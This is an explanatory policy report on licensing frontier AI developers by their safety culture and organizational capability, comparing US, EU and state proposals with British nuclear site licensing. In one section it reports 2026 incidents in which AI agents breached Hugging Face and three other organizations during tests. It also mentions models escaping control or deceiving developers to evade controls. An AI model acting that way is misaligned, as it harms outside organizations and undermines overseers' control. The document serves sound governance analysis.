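# Safety culture and organizational capability as conditions of a frontier AI license

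## What it means to license a developer and not only its model

A license is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Governments license banks, pilots, pharmacists and the operators of nuclear power stations. Since about 2023, researchers and legislators have discussed licensing frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Many of their proposals concern what the model can do, how its developer tested it and whether it is safe to release. Some would also have a public authority judge the company, including its leadership, how it manages safety and how freely its staff can challenge decisions. Nuclear regulators have judged organizations in this way for decades, and their practice is the fullest precedent for an AI license that does the same.

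### What a license adds

Several other instruments serve some of the same purposes as licensing. Under product approval, an authority examines one product, such as a new drug, and permits its sale. Certification is an assessor's statement that a product or firm meets a standard, and a firm without the certificate can usually still trade. Registration puts a firm's details on an official list, and the authority rarely has grounds to refuse an accurate form. Under liability, a court makes a firm pay for harm after the firm has caused it. A licensing body decides beforehand whether an applicant is fit to carry on the activity. It attaches conditions that bind for as long as the license lasts, and it can suspend or revoke the license if the holder breaks them.

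A legislator also has to choose what the license attaches to. A bank's license attaches to the company and so covers most of what the bank does. Other licenses cover one activity (carrying explosives by road, say), one facility or one product. For AI, the equivalents would be a license for the developer, for any training run above a certain size, for a data center, or for each model before release. Existing regimes mix these types. A British nuclear site licence, for instance, permits one company to run nuclear installations at one place.

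Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that regulation should start from the company rather than the model. Their illustrative rule would cover any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and development. Their objections to model-based rules are largely practical. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released an early version of o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, which owed much of their ability to new training methods and to extra computation when answering. o1-mini almost certainly fell below California's threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding. Developers also constantly adjust and combine old models, so a law that applies to each "new model" has to define what counts as new.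 A company's spending changes more slowly than its models, and legislators can track it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede two weaknesses in a rule that covers only big spenders. A firm could split its spending among subsidiaries, although banking and company law have long had tools against that. More seriously, the rule would miss dangerous models once small firms could afford to build them. Ball and Ramakrishnan also distinguish whom a law covers from what it requires. A law can cover companies based on the models they have trained and still regulate how those companies run themselves.

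### The vocabulary of organizational safety

The term safety culture comes from the aftermath of the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used it in its first report on the accident that year. The group's 1991 report *Safety Culture* defines it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that ensure safety issues get the attention their significance warrants, as an overriding priority. The IAEA still uses nearly the same wording. When the group revised its account of Chernobyl in 1992, it found safety culture deficient among the reactor's designers and the Soviet regulators as well as in the control room. In an AI company, safety culture shows in whether an engineer who notices something odd in a test log an hour before a deadline stops the run, and in how she expects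 her manager to react to either choice.

Organizational capability has more to do with people, skills, money and authority than with attitudes. The Nuclear Institute's Organisational Capability Working Group, a British industry body, defines it as the collective attributes that enable a licensee to understand and control the hazards of its activities and to carry out its mission safely over time. An AI company that relies on two engineers to monitor its own systems loses much of its capability if both leave for a rival. The remaining staff no longer know how to keep the systems safe, though they may care about safety as much as before.

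Management for safety is the leadership, decision processes and learning systems an organization uses to control its hazards. At an AI developer, it would include a rule about who may approve a launch, and a review after each near miss that leads managers to change the next test. Internal challenge is scrutiny of safety decisions by people inside the organization who are independent of those making them. For example, a reviewer who answers to the board might read the plan for a risky experiment and have the power to delay it even if the research director objects.

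A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in its setting. If a developer wants a new model to write code on the company's own systems, the safety case might claim that the model cannot reach outside networks, that staff see what it does, and that they can stop it within minutes. The developer would list the supporting tests under each claim so that a critic could challenge any single step.

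### The case for judging the organization

The argument for licensing the developer as well as its model starts from the limits of testing. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Schuett and Trager pointed out that nobody can reliably predict the capabilities of a new model. Researchers had repeatedly drawn new abilities out of existing models by training them a little further, connecting them to tools or rewording a request. The reliability of a reassuring test result therefore depends on how hard the testers tried and whether the developer gave them enough time.

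A regulator who waits for the finished product would also miss much of the risk, which arises before release or has little to do with any one model. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer guards a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign state steals it. It fails to vet a new employee, who sabotages its safety systems, or it quietly abolishes an internal check that existed to prevent such things. A company might also run a powerful model alongside a weaker one that holds dangerous biological data, which would be dangerous in combination. Or it might use a misaligned model, one whose behavior departs from its developer's intentions, to build or monitor other models.

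The developer decides which tests to run, who sees the results, and whether a bad result delays the launch. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that if a law applied only to models with known dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. They write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se" and liken AI companies to banks. A lapse in a bank's procedures can make a sound product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does next.

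All this supports regulating the company's procedures, which is as far as Ball and Ramakrishnan go. They leave open what a company-level law should contain, which could range from disclosure duties to nuclear-style inspection. Judging culture as well requires the further premise that procedures protect people only where staff follow them even when that means giving something up. Accident history gives this premise some support. The Nuclear Institute calls a lack of organizational capability a common theme in major accidents, and names Bhopal and Fukushima. But investigators look for such failings after they know that a disaster happened. A licensing body would have to recognize them in a company that had so far done no great harm, which is much harder.

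### The case for leaving culture alone

One can accept nearly all of that and still want the regulator to stay out of how a company runs itself internally. The government can instead require particular acts, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident, forbid particular outcomes, and make companies pay for the harm they do. Two equally safe companies may be run quite differently. Officials can check from records whether a report arrived on time, but they have to use their own judgment to assess a safety culture, and if they can close a company on that judgment, they can also misuse the power.

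Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted a federal bill that would regulate developers, including Anthropic itself, as well as their models. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers, report major incidents and submit to regular review by outside evaluators. The government could block a model only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge of this. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a Senate draft that likewise pairs a legal duty of care with a power to block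 models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of three state laws, argues for starting with mandated transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

Conduct rules work well when the regulator knows which act to require and can see whether it happened. They work less well when a duty depends on someone inside the company speaking up, because they then rely on the company's culture, even if the law doesn't mention it. Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for example, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. If junior staff keep awkward facts to themselves, the 72 hours may start late or never, and the state would have no easy way to tell.

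### Two disclosures in the summer of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began in an internal test in which OpenAI prompted models to attempt advanced attacks, and it involved an unreleased model. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage date the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face made it public on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were the likely attackers.

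Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Reuters reported a fourth case in September.

A rule that applied only at release would have come too late for OpenAI's unreleased model and would not have covered how either company ran its tests. The incidents raise questions about people and authority. Who approved an experiment in which a model was to practice attacks, and could anyone independent of the research team have refused? Who was watching while it ran, and could that person stop it without asking permission? Why did OpenAI take a week after the attack ended to find that its own agents were probably responsible? At Anthropic, the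 gap between April and the end of July raises the questions of who checks the set-up of a test and whether earlier signs reached anyone senior.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that came two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, would cover systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. On a literal reading, it might not apply to the breach that prompted it. New York's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow in another way, because it mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic loss. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

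The two cases are still weak evidence about culture. Much of what the public knows comes from the companies' own accounts, and Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading developers have recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A careful organization can still have a single failure. Disclosure may even count in a company's favor, and a licensing body that held every report against the company that made it would soon receive fewer reports.

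### The law at the end of 2026

No law in force in the United States or the European Union makes a developer's permission to operate depend on its safety culture. In *United States*, a late-November survey of the country's frontier AI rules, Tam found that none of the federal proposals for mandatory audits, incident reports or shutdown powers had become law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe one of the main bills, the FRONTIER Act, as still under revision on December 1. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Licensing exists only in proposals, such as the company charters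 in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) and the permits in The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, does address how companies are organized, covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes.

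The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Signatories to the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, also undertake to promote a "healthy risk culture". However, signing is optional, and a developer does not need a license from the Commission before it trains or releases such a model.

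American states have moved furthest on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. In September 2026 the governor signed two more laws, which regulate auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, anyone who conducts a covered AI audit will have to register from 2029, and the state will also credential independent verification organizations, private assessors that meet a higher standard. Developers do not need an audit to do business in California, but a court may consider one in a lawsuit. Illinois will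 require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, Tam reports, and Connecticut has passed legislation on whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risk, which is about as close as any state comes to internal challenge.

New York has the provision that most resembles a license. From January 1, 2027, under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The RAISE Act separately requires these companies to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance practices. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new state office will review the frameworks with a research center at Binghamton University. But the disclosure statement consists of names, addresses, major owners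 and contact persons. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, and the disclosure section gives the office no power to reject a complete and truthful statement because it doubts how the company is run.

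## What published licensing proposals ask of the organization

New York's new office will receive and file a disclosure statement from each developer, whereas a licensing body could refuse an applicant. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and members of Congress have proposed grounds for refusal. Most of these concern security, testing and reporting, often in detail. Several proposals specify the exact amount of computation at which a developer would need permission. The proposals say far less about who runs the company, whether it has enough competent people to control its own systems, and what happens to an employee who objects.

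The proposals also differ over who should hold the license. Some would license the developer, or some stage of its work, while others would have the government license only the outside experts who examine developers.

### The early designs

Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing stricter than voluntary certification or fines from a regulator after a breach, and warned that it might burden developers more than the risks of 2023's models justified. They described one license for wide deployment, which a developer would keep only while it could show that it met the safety standards. A second would cover development, because thieves can steal a model before its release, staff and outside testers use it before then, and some models are never sold.

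Organizational requirements appear in the second license, which might require a developer to secure its models and adopt "risk-reducing organizational practices", such as keeping registers of risks and safety incidents and assessing risk before each new training run. A register records what went wrong or nearly did, so it depends on staff who are willing to report problems. An assessment before training requires someone to write down what the new model might be able to do while the company can still easily change its plans. In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues write that the government could license "either the activity or the entity". They don't specify which it should license or which agency should do it.

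An unsigned memo from about the same time, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, proposes three licenses. Anyone who gathered more than about 1,000 advanced AI chips would need one for the hardware, and anyone who used them for a training run just beyond the largest at the time would need another. The third would cover release. A company that kept the model on its own servers, where it could still repair faults, would face lighter requirements than one that published the whole model for others to modify. All the criteria are technical: cybersecurity, isolation of the model until the checks are complete, and independent evaluation.

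In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. Under it, an independent oversight body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models if they maintained programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The risk management requirement concerns the organization, but the senators did not say what an adequate program would include.

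Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, described how licenses at three stages might work for Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft, which supplied the computing hardware for OpenAI's models, would hold a license for its data centers. OpenAI would apply for a second license to train a model there and a third to offer it to customers. Smith wanted developers to protect their models from theft, including by insiders, to evaluate them at regular intervals during training and before release, and to monitor them afterward. He considered the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy and a new agency as the licensing body. He did not say how a developer would lose a license, although in one variant it would have to continue meeting the requirements to keep it.

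*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing process based on the one the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to approve new types of aircraft. Before a training run above a set size, the developer applies for a training authorization. The application covers the model, the timetable, the expected capabilities, and the safety and security measures the developer has agreed to. During training, the regulator and the developer draw up a certification basis, a list of requirements with a planned experiment for each. After training, the developer runs the experiments. If the regulator accepts the results, it issues a deployment card that sets the conditions under which the model is legal.

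*Certified Safe* is based mainly on the FAA's approval of aircraft, and the approval it proposes applies to the AI model. An airline, by contrast, needs its own certificate as well as approved aircraft, and federal rules require it to have qualified people in named management posts, including a director of safety.

None of these designs became law. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report very large training runs, but no model had reached the reporting threshold when *Certified Safe* appeared, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers to put advanced models through a federal evaluation program before release, but Congress has not passed it. The California and New York laws include the parts of Anderljung and colleagues' scheme that give officials information, such as incident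 reports, but neither creates a license that depends on meeting safety standards. The Department of Commerce, one of the homes Smith suggested, has an institute that tests AI models, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but CAISI cannot refuse a developer permission to operate.

### Proposals still in play

The most elaborate current licensing plan is *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI. A developer would need a training license for any model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train. A data center that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second would need a compute license. The compute threshold is low, since roughly 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it, and a site of exactly that size would take about three years to train a model at the training threshold. Firms that build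 products on a licensed model would need an application license and would have to declare the product's purpose and sector. Approval would be automatic for products that closely resembled one already licensed.

ControlAI lists "licensing frontier AI developers" among the regulator's tasks, but most of what an applicant must show concerns the model. The applicant would submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that became too dangerous. The regulator could also set standards for cybersecurity, physical security, reliability and insider threats. Some outcomes would be illegal regardless of the plan, such as an AI system that improves other AI systems. As written, one of these bans forbids developing a system "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which is the reverse of what ControlAI must mean, and a legislator would have to correct it.

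A bipartisan commission modeled on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would run the regulator. A separate AI Security Board could order a company to shut down a dangerous model or application. ControlAI sets out no procedure for withdrawing the training license itself, so it does not address the case of a developer whose current models look safe but whose management has become careless.

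Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's September 2026 bill, H.R. 10538, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, according to the sponsors' summary. Their definition includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. A company that broke the ban or the pause would face "the corporate death penalty", and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The News International's report of AI training permits, with the same maximum sentence, appears to concern this bill. Later development would depend on the department's rules, but the summary doesn't indicate whether they would cover how a developer is run.

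Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan for federal charters looks more promising in this respect because she models it on banking. American bank supervisors rate a bank's management as well as its capital and loan quality, and they supervise poorly rated banks more closely. A charter for AI companies that closely followed banking practice would therefore include an assessment of the company's management.

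The newest proposal came on November 30 from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that developers' own decisions largely determine how dangerous AI becomes. Whether humans lose control of a model depends partly, in his view, on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Both remarks are about organizations, but his five principles for legislation deal mostly with procedures. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), they are:

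- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent safety tests, with government power to block models that officials judge unsafe;
- evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access";
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor;
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further.

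InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that government agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests, and that the power to block could apply to training as well as release. Under Amodei's proposal, the government would control particular steps rather than license the developer itself, and a company could continue its other work while one model was on hold. Casar replied that a blog post was no substitute for a law and that Congress should pass his ban.

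None of these plans is close to enactment. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders want an AI bill, although the White House may resist one. Unless H.R. 10538 passes before the present Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

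### Licensing the examiner instead

Amodei's licensed third parties come from a different approach, in which the government oversees the organizations that check developers. Anthropic had already detailed this approach in its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), issued in June when Amodei published an earlier essay on AI policy. The framework would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. They would also publish a risk report every six months, certify each year that they had followed their own safety framework, and report critical incidents within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York.

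Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review of its risk report. Anthropic suggests that the government explore licensing these evaluators. To qualify, evaluators would have to certify their independence, which could mean disclosing funding, shareholdings, board seats and employment. Agencies could also rate evaluators and assign the highest-rated ones at random, so that developers could not pick the most lenient.

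These questions are about an organization, particularly who pays it and whom it answers to. Anthropic asks them of the evaluator but not of the developer's own safety reviewers, who may own shares in the company whose launch they review.

Anthropic proposes one remedy that resembles suspending a license. If a developer has not published a required report, or has given its evaluator too little time or access, an agency might bar it from deploying further covered models until it fixes the problem. A procedural fault could therefore stop a company from releasing a new model. Anthropic presents this as one option among several, and another would make the agency go to court for every remedy. Its draft bill takes the more cautious course and leaves the decision to a federal judge. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), even these ideas went well beyond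 anything Washington was seriously considering in June. Axios also expected critics to accuse Anthropic of protecting its own dominance.

Similarly, under the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the government would license or register the outside auditors who examine a developer, but the developer itself would not need a license. The bill's thresholds, $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, are ten times those in Anthropic's framework, so a company could grow very large before the bill applied to it. This bill, too, will need reintroduction in January unless Congress passes it first.

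Dean Ball, who co-wrote the case for company-level regulation, goes furthest toward private oversight in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies authorized by the government would certify developers who chose to take part, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Uncertified developers could still operate, but without that protection. Anthropic rejects this arrangement and holds that compliance with federal rules should not shield a company from liability under state law.

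The weak point of all these schemes is the capacity of the examiners. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reviews a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. It concludes that the requirement would have force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every release. It also doubts the need to build a market of private assessors from scratch, since there are roughly five frontier developers to examine and government assessors might be faster and more independent. California is still going ahead with its register of auditors, and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026).

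Opponents of pre-release approval see little difference between these arrangements and a license. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article, quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, on a plan he attributed to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The plan would create a body resembling the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers under SEC supervision. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licenses, and predicted long waits for approval. His objection is to delays in testing models. If the new body copied FINRA closely, it would also examine the developer, since FINRA reviews a brokerage's supervisory system and its supervisors' experience before admitting it.

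### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who needs permission, and for what | What the developer must show about itself | Who judges | How permission is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Developers, for wide deployment and perhaps for development | Security, incident registers, risk assessment before training | An agency still to be chosen | Failure to keep meeting safety standards |
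| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | Developers of advanced general-purpose models | Programs for risk management, testing, data governance and incident reports | Independent oversight body | No procedure in the one-page text |
| Smith, 2024 | Data centers; developers, for training and again for deployment | Information security, including against insiders; evaluation and monitoring | Commerce, Energy or a new agency | No procedure, but duties continue after the grant |
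| *Certified Safe*, 2024 | Developers, before training and again before deployment | Agreed safety and security measures | A regulator on the FAA pattern | Deployment is legal only within the conditions on the card |
| ControlAI | Developers above 10^25 operations; large data centers; application builders | Risk plans with shutdown procedures; insider-threat standards | Independent commission | Board may shut down a model or application |
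| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | Nobody may build superintelligence; other advanced work waits for rules | Left to the new department | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Corporate death penalty; up to 20 years in prison |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Possibly evaluators; developers need no license | Accountable officer, yearly certification, anonymous reporting channels | Independent evaluators, then an agency or court | Possible bar on new deployments until faults are corrected |
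| Amodei, November 2026 | Evaluators; developers need no license but must pass tests at set steps | Risk assessments; access for embedded evaluators | Government agencies or licensed third parties | Government may block training or deployment |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Auditors; developers need no license | Incident reports, audits, continuing safety assessments | Auditors and the Department of Commerce | Commerce may suspend work on a model |

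### Leadership, staffing and dissent

Several of these documents open with a failure inside a company and then prescribe tests for the model. Smith begins with OpenAI's board dismissing Sam Altman and then reinstating him in November 2023, which he treats as proof that self-regulation has limits, but none of his license requirements would have applied to the board. *Certified Safe* names "ineffective corporate governance" among the causes of risk and cites a report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to rush its tests to meet a launch date, but the approval it recommends rests on "experiments performed upon the product". The 2023 memo explains that developers leave known flaws unrepaired when a repair looks too expensive. It recommends better cybersecurity and independent evaluation, which might reveal the flaw without changing how the company weighs the cost.

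Anthropic's framework contains the clearest exceptions. A developer would have to "identify the corporate officer primarily accountable for the framework's implementation" and maintain "anonymous internal channels for employees and contractors" who want to raise compliance concerns or warn of serious public risks. The framework would also make it illegal to retaliate against people who report to the authorities in good faith, or to use contracts that stop them from reporting.

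The agency can question the named officer, but the framework does not require a test of her competence or that she be able to stop a launch. Anonymous channels deliver warnings but do not oblige the recipient to answer them. A company could fulfill both duties and still ignore every warning. The criteria in the table do not include internal challenge, and security rules may even work against it. A program for catching insiders who copy files can easily lead a company to treat an employee collecting evidence for a complaint as a thief, so it needs the protections that Anthropic puts beside it.

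Staffing gets still less attention. Anderljung and colleagues and Smith insist that the regulator hire enough experts, because otherwise industry will know more than the officials who oversee it. Neither sets a comparable requirement for the developer, and Common Dreams' account of the five principles doesn't include one either. Yet Anthropic's actions suggest that staffing matters. InfoCom reports that dozens of its technical staff have moved to alignment, security and monitoring work, that more than 100 others will follow, and that the company has delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. A licensing body with a staffing criterion would ask whether those people were enough and whether they would still be in those jobs as the next launch approached.

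Third-party governance audits, which examine a company's decision processes as well as its models, had some early support. Anderljung and colleagues cite a survey of 51 experts in which 87 percent favored them. The sample is small, and it is easier to agree that audits are desirable than to agree on what would make a company fail one. Most of the texts that come closest to addressing boards or culture are voluntary, including the White House accord, with its board committee, and the European code of practice, with its "healthy risk culture". New York requires developers to describe their internal governance practices but sets no standard for them.

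Some of these omissions look deliberate. One safeguard that Anthropic suggests would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an evaluator with a conflict of interest, or an evaluation that found significant danger. Officials can check most of that list from documents, which limits their room for bias and makes the rules easier to defend in court. But the safeguard would also remove the discretion that a culture criterion requires, so the agency could not act against a developer whose engineers had stopped reporting problems if its paperwork was complete.

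A regulator could add organizational criteria to some of these plans without rewriting them. ControlAI's list of standards is explicitly open-ended. Anthropic's plan would require each developer's safety framework to explain how the company makes development and deployment decisions, and an agency could ask for evidence that the company follows that process. The plan would also let evaluators publish concerns about "the developer's conduct in connection with the review process". An evaluator could then report that managers withheld a document or coached staff before an interview, which would be evidence of how the company responds to scrutiny.

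## How the British nuclear site licence regulates the organization

Hardly any of the AI proposals would require a developer to show that it has enough competent people to control its systems. A British nuclear operator has to show this before it gets a license and for as long as it holds one. It also has to control any reorganization that might make its site less safe, and the regulator can order it to stop one already under way.

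### The statute and the regulator

Britain has licensed nuclear reactors since the early 1960s and now does so under the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*. According to *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), a commentary by the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, section 1 of the Act forbids anyone to operate a reactor without a nuclear site licence. Only a corporate body can hold a licence, and it cannot transfer the licence. The regulator must attach the conditions it "considers necessary or desirable in the interests of safety" and has broad discretion in choosing them.

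The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) took over as nuclear regulator for England, Wales and Scotland in 2014. Its Chief Nuclear Inspector exercises the licensing power, according to ONR's *The Processing of Licence Applications for New Nuclear Sites*.

According to its guide for applicants, *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), ONR may grant a license once it is satisfied that the site is suitable and that the applicant has adequate organizational capability and arrangements to manage nuclear safety. The safety report that justifies the start of construction can come later, once the company is a licensee. ONR therefore judges the organization before it has the full safety argument for the plant. It sees an advantage in granting the license early, because the company then develops its procedures and safety case under binding conditions.

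### Thirty-six conditions and one formula

ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to every nuclear site licence. They fill 24 small pages of ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) and cover subjects as varied as the site fence, emergency plans, radioactive waste and the company's staffing.

About twenty of the conditions require, in these or similar words, that the licensee "shall make and implement adequate arrangements" for some purpose, such as training staff or controlling changes to the plant. Usually the licensee must also submit to ONR for approval any parts of the arrangements that ONR specifies, and it may not alter an approved part without ONR's approval.

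Under this formula the licensee writes its own procedures and ONR judges whether they are good enough. A licensee can break the condition by having poor arrangements, or by having good ones that its staff ignore. It must also keep records that demonstrate its compliance, normally for 30 years. The conditions do not define "adequate", so ONR makes the initial judgment, which a licensee can ask a court to review.

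This approach allows one set of conditions to cover sites with little in common. ONR licenses the two reactors under construction at Hinkley Point C, a GE Healthcare plant at Amersham and the waste stores of Sellafield, and a fixed staffing rule would suit few of them. But a licensee cannot learn from the condition itself how much is enough. ONR fills the gap with long guides for its inspectors, which licensees also read. The industry's Safety Directors' Forum also publishes guides, through a working group that includes ONR. ONR tells inspectors to treat a licensee's arrangements for organizational change as sufficient for compliance if they are consistent with the Forum's guides. Companies gain some certainty from this, but they also help write the standard by which ONR judges them.

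### Licence Condition 36

Licence Condition 36, headed "Organisational capability", has six paragraphs.

The first paragraph requires the licensee to have enough money and staff to run the site safely, and to keep both at an adequate level. It does not mention arrangements, so even an excellent recruitment plan does not satisfy it if the posts stay empty.

Inspectors do not normally audit the company's finances. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) tells them to watch for indirect signs that money is short, such as late maintenance, unfilled vacancies, or unfunded plant improvements. They first check for another explanation, since a company may be unable to find a rare specialist. If money still looks like the cause, senior ONR staff discuss it with the licensee and may examine its accounts and investment plans. In rare cases they may hire a financial expert. Where a parent company controls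 the budget, ONR may ask to see its agreement with the licensee, but the licensee remains responsible for safety.

The second paragraph requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. ONR interprets this to cover the board, corporate headquarters, and support departments such as procurement and human resources, as well as decisions by a parent company that could weaken the licensee. The licensee should assume that any post or change could affect safety management unless it can demonstrate otherwise.

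The third and fourth paragraphs are the usual clauses on approval. The fifth requires the licensee to classify changes by their significance for safety and to document why each proposed change is safe. The sixth lets ONR direct the licensee to halt a change, and the licensee may not resume it without ONR's consent. ONR expects to use this power rarely and to settle most disagreements by discussion.

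### Training, authority, management and supervision

Four other conditions govern the people whose numbers and structure Condition 36 protects.

Condition 10 requires suitable training for everyone on site who is responsible for operations that may affect safety. Condition 12 requires that only "suitably qualified and experienced persons" perform duties that may affect safety, and ONR applies this up to director level. Under the same condition, the licensee appoints "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise operations that may affect plant safety. If ONR notifies the licensee that it considers one of them unfit, that person may not continue in the role. This is ONR's most direct power over an individual operator in the standard conditions, although it can also object to members of a licensee's nuclear safety committee.

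Condition 17 requires management systems that "give due priority to safety", including quality management of everything that may affect safety. Condition 26 requires the licensee to ensure that nobody carries out an operation that may affect safety except under the control and supervision of qualified people it has appointed for that purpose. A licensee that lets an unsupervised shift do such work breaches this condition even if its written procedures are good.

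### The regulator's levers

Four kinds of formal intervention recur throughout the conditions. The handbook does not define them, but their effects are clear from how the conditions use them.

| Lever | What ONR does with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Activates a requirement that otherwise lies dormant | Names the parts of a training scheme that the licensee must submit (Condition 10) |
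| Approval | Fixes a document, so that the licensee cannot alter it alone | Approves selected operating rules (Condition 23) |
| Consent | Releases a hold point | Lets construction move to its next stage (Condition 19) |
| Direction | Orders the licensee to act or to stop | Shuts down a plant, operation or process (Condition 31) |

ONR must use its licence powers in writing, and it can later revise or withdraw an approval, consent or direction. Many of the other requirements depend on what ONR specifies. If ONR has not specified a part of the staffing arrangements for approval, the licensee can rewrite that part without asking ONR. ONR can therefore supervise one site more closely than another under identical licence conditions.

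### The nuclear baseline

Judging whether a reorganization is safe requires knowing what organization the site needs. A licensee documents this in its nuclear baseline, which sets out the structure, staffing and skills it needs to manage nuclear safety. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) calls the baseline "a formal expression of the people safety case".

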